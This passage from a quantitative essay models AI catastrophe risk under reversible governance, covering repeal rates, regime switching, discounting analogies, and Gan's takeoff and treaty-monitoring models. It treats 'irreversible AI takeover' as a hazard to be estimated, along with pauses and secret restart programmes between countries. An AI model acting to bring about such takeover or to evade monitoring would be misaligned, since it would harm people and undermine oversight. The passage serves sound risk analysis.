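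When governance starts out lax, reversibility can raise or lower the probability, depending on the model it is compared with. The probability is 7.1 points higher than in the one-way model and 2.5 points higher than under the steady trend, because both assume that progress on regulation is never undone. But it is 10.9 points lower than in a model in which governments never regulate. Adding reversible governance could therefore make a forecast that ignores regulation more optimistic, but would probably make a scenario such as Plan A, in which the agreement holds, more pessimistic.

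If the two hazards are swapped, so that strict rules are more dangerous, a permanent strict law gives 39.3%, and the possibility of repeal lowers this to 28.4%.

Results from a strict start are also sensitive to the repeal rate. The figures below keep the enactment rate at the hypothetical 0.25 and use repeal rates estimated from past policies.

| Source of the repeal rate | r per year | Probability of catastrophe from a strict start |
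|---|---|---|
| US state ballot measures | 0.003 | 9.8% |
| US executive orders, next presidential term | 0.029 | 11.8% |
| AI policies since 2023, lower end of the interval | 0.07 | 14.6% |
| AI policies since 2023, mean | 0.27 | 23.1% |
| AI policies since 2023, upper end of the interval | 0.62 | 29.4% |

A model with permanent strict rules is nearly right if AI rules prove as durable as state ballot measures, but it understates the risk by more than half if they are as fragile as the recent record suggests. The interval for AI policies alone spans about 15 percentage points, ten times the largest gap between models with the same average hazard. For a ten-year forecast, a modeller with limited time should therefore work on estimating the repeal rate before refining how the model represents the switches.

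### The spread between runs

Reversibility has a clearer effect on the spread of results than on their average. With an even chance of starting strict and the example's rates, the average run has five strict years, with a standard deviation of 2.8. About 4% of runs have no strict years, and another 4% have only strict years. A model with the hazard fixed at 3% can't produce either history.

The probability of catastrophe can also vary between runs, from 9.5% to 39.3%. Its standard deviation is 8.4 percentage points with switching, compared with 14.9 points if the regime is drawn once. This spread can be ignored when only the overall probability of catastrophe is needed, but a safety agency planning its staffing, or a government deciding whether it needs a fallback in case its main law is repealed, needs to know how long the lax periods might last.

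For some outputs, models with the same average level of governance differ only in the spread of their results. Suppose again that strict rules cut research to a third of full speed, and ignore growth in compute and AI's feedback to research. In all these models, a developer completes an average of 6.7 years' worth of full-speed research in ten years, because progress is a linear function of the time spent under strict rules. The standard deviation is zero with governance fixed at the average, 1.9 years with switching and 3.3 years if the regime is drawn once. Jensen's inequality affects the average only when the output is a curved function of that time, as survival is.

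### Very fast and very slow switching

Changing both rates together lengthens or shortens the example's four-year spells but leaves the average hazard at 3%, as long as the example is equally likely to start under strict or lax governance.

| Average length of a spell | Probability of catastrophe | Standard deviation of the strict share |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching zero | 25.9% | 0 |
| About 5 months | 25.9% | 0.10 |
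| 4 years | 25.4% | 0.28 |
| 40 years | 24.7% | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 24.4% | 0.50 |

When switching is very fast, each run contains so many strict and lax spells that cumulative hazard is almost the same across runs. Mandjes and Spreij prove that survival then approaches exp(−h̄t), where h̄ is the average of the hazards weighted by the long-run share of time in each regime. They also cite a result that the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the switching speed. In the example, switching ten times as fast cuts the gap from 0.48 percentage points to 0.06.

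They add that rapid switching between states of a whole economy is unrealistic, and the same is true of national AI laws. Rapid switching is more realistic for company policy, but a ten-year model could replace pauses as short as OpenAI's in 2026 with a small average slowdown and lose very little accuracy.

When switching is very slow, governance changes within ten years in hardly any run, and the result approaches a mixture of fixed-governance runs with different starting regimes. State ballot measures are close to this limit. If the modeller knows the starting regime, a single fixed-governance run is a good approximation.

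If the starting regime is drawn from the long-run shares, the probability of catastrophe at any switching speed lies between these two limits. This holds for any number of regimes, and modellers can use it to check a simulation. For example, the three-regime chain with a "rebuilding" stage spends a third of the time under strict rules, half under lax rules and a sixth rebuilding. If the hazard while rebuilding is a hypothetical 3%, the slow limit is 27.2% and the fast limit is 28.3%. A simulation with those long-run shares that gave 31% would contain an error.

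Population biologists use the same pair of limits to study species in environments that change at random. In *Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations* (2019), three species compete while the environment switches between supporting a large population and a small one. When switching is slow, a species' chance of taking over is the plain average of its chances in the two constant environments. When switching is fast, its chance is the same as in a constant environment that supports a population smaller than the average of the two.

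When governance switches quickly, the constant strictness that best replaces it is not always the average strictness. The example's formula, 0.05 − 0.04g, gives the average hazard of 3% at the average strictness, g = 0.5. If each equal increase in strictness instead cut the hazard by the same proportion, g = 0.5 would give a hazard of 2.2% and a ten-year probability of 20.0%. Reversibility would then seem to add more than five percentage points to the probability, but only because the modeller had averaged strictness instead of the hazard.

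Whether switching is fast depends on the rest of the model. In *Evolution of a Fluctuating Population in a Randomly Switching Environment* (2017), switching is fast if the fluctuations average out before the population's make-up settles. In a catastrophe model, the speed of switching should be compared with how quickly the hazard accumulates. If the example's hazards were ten times as high, at 10% and 50% a year, the same four-year spells would count as much slower. The probability of catastrophe would be 95.0% with the hazard fixed at the average, 91.1% with switching and 81.3% with the regime drawn once. The gaps between models with equal averages are small in the main example partly because its hazards are low.

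### How persistence changed the value of the distant future

Economists faced the same problem when valuing benefits that arrive centuries from now. They multiply a future benefit by a discount factor, exp(−R), where R is the sum of the yearly interest rates until the benefit arrives. This is the survival formula with interest rates in place of hazards, so uncertainty about future rates raises the average discount factor just as uncertainty about H raises average survival.

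Newell and Pizer (2003) give an example in *Discounting the distant future*. At a constant discount rate of 4%, $1,000 in 200 years is worth 34 cents today. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever, the average rate is still 4%, but the money is worth $68 today. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% case. The result depends on the rate persisting, because if high rates were soon followed by low ones, they would mostly cancel out.

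Newell and Pizer used two centuries of data on US government bonds to see how persistent real interest rates are. They fitted one model in which rates tend to return to a long-run average and another, a random walk, in which changes are permanent. They then simulated 100,000 possible paths for each model, starting at 4%.

| | Rates return to an average | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money in 100 years, relative to a constant 4% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
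| Value of money in 400 years, relative to a constant 4% | 131 times | 43,102 times |
| Value of preventing a ton of carbon emissions, relative to a constant 4% | +14% | +82% |

The carbon values change much less than the 400-year figures because most of the damage counted in them happens sooner. Statistical tests could not clearly distinguish between the two models, even with 202 years of data. Newell and Pizer prefer the random walk, partly because it predicted the later years better when fitted to the earlier ones. Modellers of AI governance have far less data, so they are even less likely to learn from it how persistent a regime will be.

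The two-regime example shows the same pattern when run for a century. Survival is 5.0% with the hazard fixed at 3%, 5.4% with switching and 18.7% if the regime is drawn once. Survival is highest with a single draw because almost all the runs that survive a hundred years are under the strict regime. The average hazard among surviving runs has by then fallen to about 1.1%, whereas with switching it never falls below 2.9%. Regime persistence can therefore strongly affect a very long forecast even though it matters little over ten years.

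Groom, Koundouri and colleagues (2004), in a working paper also called *Discounting the distant future*, applied more flexible models to the same interest rates. One model, which switches between regimes with average rates of 3.3% and 5.6%, lowers the value of preventing carbon emissions by 9% compared with a constant 4% rate. Another, in which the link between one year's rate and the next changes gradually, raises the value by 152%. Koundouri, Pantelidis and colleagues (2007) published a later version under the same title.

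The 9% fall seems to contradict Jensen's inequality, probably because the average rates being compared differ. The fitted model has low-rate spells of 7.5 years and high-rate spells of 12 years, so it should spend about 38% of the time in the low-rate regime, giving a long-run average rate of roughly 4.7%. The paper puts the low-rate share at 68%, which doesn't fit those spells. In the simulations, the effective discount rate starts at 4%, rises to 4.3% after 40 years and only later falls. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of switching with that of a higher average rate.

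The 152% rise may have a similar problem. The effective rate in that model drops to 2.8% within 20 years, while the random walk's is still 3.85%. This quick fall probably reflects a lower expected rate as well as uncertainty. Groom and colleagues have a reason to prefer this model, since it gave the most accurate forecasts over 30 years. The regime-switching model came second on most of their measures. But the difference between −9% and +152% does not isolate the effect of persistence.

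### Making a fair comparison

Matching the average hazard tests whether a simpler model could replace the reversible one. It is unsuitable for measuring how much the risk of repeal matters, because repeal does most of its harm by changing that average. Reporting results with and without matching avoids confusion. For example, when governance starts strict, the possibility of repeal raises the result by 13 percentage points, and a fixed model with the right average hazard reproduces the new result to within half a point.

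The right average is the one over the forecast period, given the starting regime. In the example, this is 2.6% a year for a strict start and 3.4% for a lax one. Using the long-run average of 3% instead would give a probability of 25.9%, and reversibility from a strict start would seem to lower it by 3.4 points. Similarly, Newell and Pizer started their simulations at 4% instead of the actual bond rate of about 3%, because rates seemed likely to rise soon and that would have distorted the comparison with a constant rate. They also removed a small upward drift that their method would otherwise have added to the average rate.

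The modeller should check whether the original hazard already includes possible repeals. If experts allowed for repeals when they gave a 26% chance of catastrophe, the fixed hazard derived from that figure includes them, and adding more would count them twice. If they assumed that today's rules would stay in place, the repeals need to be added. Surveys often leave this unclear, so it is safest to ask experts for a separate hazard under each regime. Companies' beliefs about repeal should also be the same in both models, or the comparison will include the effect of companies anticipating repeal.

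Using the same random draws in both models makes the comparison more precise. In each pair of runs, the program draws separate sets of numbers for enactments, repeals and the catastrophe. It can time the catastrophe in the same way as a repeal whose rate changes. Keeping the sets separate stops an extra repeal in one model from changing the enactment dates or the catastrophe draw in the other.

When the one-way and reversible models both start lax and share random draws, the first enactment comes on the same date in both, and 29% of pairs have identical histories because no repeal follows within the decade. If the one-way run has a catastrophe, so does the reversible run, because it has at least as many lax years. The outcomes differ in only 7.1% of pairs. Estimating the difference in catastrophe risk with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 66,000 pairs with shared draws,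 or about 371,000 with independent draws.

The number of runs matters most when the averages match, because the gaps are so small. If each run simply records whether a catastrophe happened, the number needed for a standard error of 0.1 points is

0.254 × 0.746 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 190,000

With 10,000 such runs, the standard error would be 0.44 points, almost as large as the 0.48-point gap between switching and a fixed hazard, so the modeller could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. A better method is to calculate 1 − exp(−H) for each run and average those probabilities, which removes the randomness of whether a catastrophe occurs. About 7,100 runs are enough with this method.

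A model this small can be solved exactly with the matrix formula, without simulation. Gu and colleagues found that exact formulas also worked better than simulation for measuring how sensitive their results were to small changes in the inputs. A larger model, in which the hazard depends on capability or the repeal rate depends on past incidents, will usually need simulation. The modeller can test the simulation program by switching those feedbacks off and checking that it gives 22.5% from a strict start and 28.4% from a lax one.

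## When does the timing of a reversal matter?

The date of a repeal matters when danger is concentrated in a short period, or when rules have effects that last after repeal. The two-regime example has neither feature, so ten years that include six strict ones carry the same risk in any order. In Gan's models of the takeoff period, timing matters for both reasons, since most of the danger falls within a few months, and safety knowledge and compute both build up during a pause.

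### Four equations for the takeoff period

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures time t in months and capability F on a scale from 0 (AI that automates coding) to 1 (AI that surpasses top human experts). Four equations describe the company:

- Compute: K = K₀ × exp(Gt). In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months.
- Capability: dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK). Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI speeds up research.
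- Safety knowledge: dS/dt = σ × y(s). Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, and y is 1 at the usual share of 5%. Returns diminish, so using all compute for safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.
- Catastrophe hazard: λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S). The terms in brackets are the state hazard and the step hazard, and knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post on domestic regulation. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, lowers that to about 40%. The post offers these numbers "for the sake of example", so they are judgments rather than estimates from data. Gan also cites lower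 figures, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

Gan finds σ by assuming that the safety-case regime works like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with the usual safety research and no growth in compute. A value of 0.086 a month then brings 75% down to 40%. At that value, each month of research lowers every later hazard by 8.3%.

### Danger in the last three months

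At full speed, the company needs 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months for the second. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in those last three months.

Suppose a rule halves the hazard while it is in force and has no effect afterwards. If it covers the first 15 months of an 18-month period and a government then repeals it, the probability of catastrophe is 70%. If it covers only the last three months, the probability is 58%. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, these probabilities would be 55% and 72%, reversing the ranking. A model that uses one average hazard for the whole period can therefore be badly wrong about which repeals matter.

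### Adding a repeal rate

Gan's model has no repeal rate, so the following calculations extend it and are not results from the paper. Suppose a rule pauses development for a year and then caps research compute so that the company follows its original schedule a year late. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months. At the hypothetical repeal rate of 0.25 a year, the rule survives that long with probability exp(−0.25 × 2.5), or 54%. If a repeal cancelled all its protection, the risk would be

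0.54 × 40% + 0.46 × 75% = 56%

A model that treats a repeal in month 29 like one in month one leaves out two things that accumulate, safety knowledge and compute. The company keeps the safety knowledge it has already gained, which lowers the risk. But compute quadruples in a year, so a company that escapes the cap as soon as a twelve-month pause ends restarts at twice its original speed and completes the takeoff in 11 months instead of 18. It finishes only five months later than if it had never paused, so seven of the twelve months of delay are lost, along with the safety research the company would have done in them.

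The table applies Gan's equations to different repeal dates, with the safety share held at 5%. The second column keeps Gan's assumption that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however fast it happens. The third replaces this with the assumption that the danger rises in proportion to speed, relative to the original schedule.

| Month of repeal | Catastrophe probability, Gan's step hazard | Catastrophe probability, step hazard that rises with speed |
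|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 67% |
| 12 | 52% | 59% |
| 19 | 44% | 54% |
| 23 | 39% | 51% |
| 27 | 36% | 47% |
| Never | 40% | 40% |

Early repeals do the most damage because they leave less time to build up the knowledge that would have protected everything later. The opposite is true of a rule that protects only while it is in force. At a repeal rate of 0.25 a year, the risk averaged over all possible repeal dates is about 46% in the second column and 49% in the third, compared with 56% if repeal cancelled everything.

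In the second column, a repeal after about month 23 leaves less risk than no repeal, because a faster finish means less time with dangerous AI in use and the company has by then learned most of what it will learn. The third column shows that this result depends on the assumption about speed, so it would be a poor argument for lifting a cap late in the takeoff period.

### When is a repealed pause worse than no pause?

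Even the worst case in the table, 67%, is below the 75% risk of never pausing. To see when a pause backfires, start with Gan's formula for the value of a short one:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff period, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard saved. It falls as capability rises, because standing still becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains to be reduced. With the usual safety research, the value turns negative at month 15.9.

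The formula assumes that the company restarts at its original pace. Gan proves that, under this assumption, the length of a pause doesn't affect whether it helps or harms. That depends on when the pause starts. A repeal can therefore make a useful pause less useful, but not harmful.

Growing compute changes the effect of a pause. Gan calculates the extreme case in which safety research teaches nothing and the company restarts with all the compute it has built up. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster climb afterwards removes 0.201 by reducing the time spent with more dangerous AI. A 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

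With Gan's step hazard, a pause at the start helps even if a sudden repeal ends it. This result weakens, and may fail, if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, so that faster progress makes each gain in capability more dangerous. Gan acknowledges this possibility. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, because compute not used for capability research could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

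With the speed-dependent step hazard from the third column, a one-year pause followed by an uncapped restart is worse than no pause if the productivity of safety research is below about 15% of Gan's fitted value. For a five-year pause, the threshold is about 50%. Compute doubles every six months, so after five years it has grown 1,024-fold, research restarts at 32 times its original speed, and the whole takeoff takes about a month. A longer pause produces more safety knowledge, but more is also needed to offset the faster restart.

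As Gan points out, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so a modeller can't say which side of these thresholds the world is on. But the thresholds suggest that the part of a law most worth protecting may be the cap that slows the restart. A repeal that lifted the pause but kept the cap would do much less harm than one that removed both.

### Should a pause start early or late?

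The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is riskier and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that an early pause is usually better because the knowledge gained during it protects every later step. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start that moves research compute into safety and then restarts at the original pace cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no pause that starts later cuts it further.

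The best start date moves substantially later only if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of early knowledge stops being useful. In that case, starting in month 9.2 is best and lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately.

A high enough repeal rate reverses even that result. At the hypothetical rate of 0.25 a year, a law passed at the start of the takeoff period has an 83% chance of surviving to month 9.2, which reduces the expected benefit of the later pause to about 40 points. If a repeal during the pause would reduce the benefit of both versions by the same share, the immediate pause is better at any repeal rate above about 0.09 a year. The AI Futures Project also lists the possibility that the government changes its mind among the reasons not to wait, but does not calculate its effect.

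### The odds of a five-year pause

The AI Futures Project expects domestic rules to last for a fairly limited time and considers stability much more important for international agreements, which could provide years or decades of extra time. Plan A's pause, for instance, lasts from 2035 to 2040. At a repeal rate of 0.25 a year, a five-year pause has an exp(−1.25), or 29%, chance of lasting its full term. A 90% chance requires a repeal rate of −ln(0.9) ÷ 5, or about 0.02 a year.

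If either of two countries can end the pause, their repeal rates add. The table assumes both countries have the same rate and uses the rates estimated earlier from past policies, along with the hypothetical rate.

| Basis for each country's repeal rate | Rate per year | Chance of lasting five years if one country can end it | Chance if either of two can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state ballot measures | 0.003 | 99% | 97% |
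| US executive orders, next presidential term | 0.029 | 87% | 75% |
| Two-regime example (hypothetical) | 0.25 | 29% | 8% |
| AI policies since 2023 | 0.27 | 26% | 7% |

With two countries, each needs a rate of about 0.01 for a 90% chance. Adding the rates counts some exits twice if the same crisis would drive both countries out. None of these policies is a treaty between rivals, so the table is better for seeing what an agreement would need than for predicting how long one would last.

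Plan A's pause would also happen at roughly the top of Gan's capability scale, where his takeoff period ends. The one-month takeoff calculation applies to a pause at the bottom of the scale, so we can infer little from it about what would follow if Plan A collapsed.

### An agreement with its own end date

A constant repeal rate makes an agreement equally likely to collapse at every moment while it is in force. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the agreement instead weakens over time, for reasons inside the model. A leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, and either can secretly restart. If the follower restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes.

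Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, although the visible gap in capability stays the same. The later the programme starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond.

Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive at a price both countries will pay. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If w is the response time in months, deterrence requires a monitoring rate, in expected discoveries per month, of at least

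ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring costs each country 27 times this rate, so neither will pay for a rate above (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 27, or 0.056. The two limits are equal when w is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer supportable.

Other terms move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
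|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

The game also stops applying at month 31.8, because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret programme to catch up. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and describes the dates as conditional on them, not as estimates of a treaty's lifetime. When Gan replaces the example's catastrophe risks with the much higher ones from the takeoff model, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart.

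A modeller could represent such an end date with a repeal rate that jumps on that date. With a hypothetical rate of 0.02 a year until month 18.9 and 1.0 a year afterwards, the agreement has a 97% chance of reaching that month but only a 23% chance of lasting three years. The earlier rate should be above zero, because in Gan's game mutual racing remains a possible outcome even while cooperation is supportable.

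The loss from a reversal again depends on what the pause has already achieved. In Gan's simulations, an open race carries an 80% risk of a global catastrophe. A mutual pause with safety research lowers that risk to 27% if the pause lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and 2.3% if it lasts 36. Interpolating between these figures gives a risk of about 12% if the pause ends at month 18.9 and both countries restart openly. With a constant repeal rate of 0.25 a year, a planned three-year pause would leave an average risk of about 16%, compared with 43% if a repeal cancelled all protection.

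These low figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger from the other. If both countries' AI remains dangerous until each finishes, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower does less safety research.

### Limits that bind at the wrong time

A monthly risk ceiling, or a rule that companies do research only with older AI models, slows the leader late in the takeoff period, which can raise the global probability of catastrophe if a rival keeps racing. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling lowers the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule lowers it to 68%. But the global probability rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the older-models rule.

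Limiting how companies divide their compute spreads the delay more evenly. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety research throughout, the global probability falls to 41%.

At full speed, the leader's hazard does not reach Gan's ceiling until month 13, so repealing the ceiling before then would leave the risk at 80%, as in an open race, instead of 97%. This comparison also assumes that the first to finish ends the danger. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it too has finished, the global risk is 99% with or without the ceiling and 97% under the older-models rule, so neither rule raises it.
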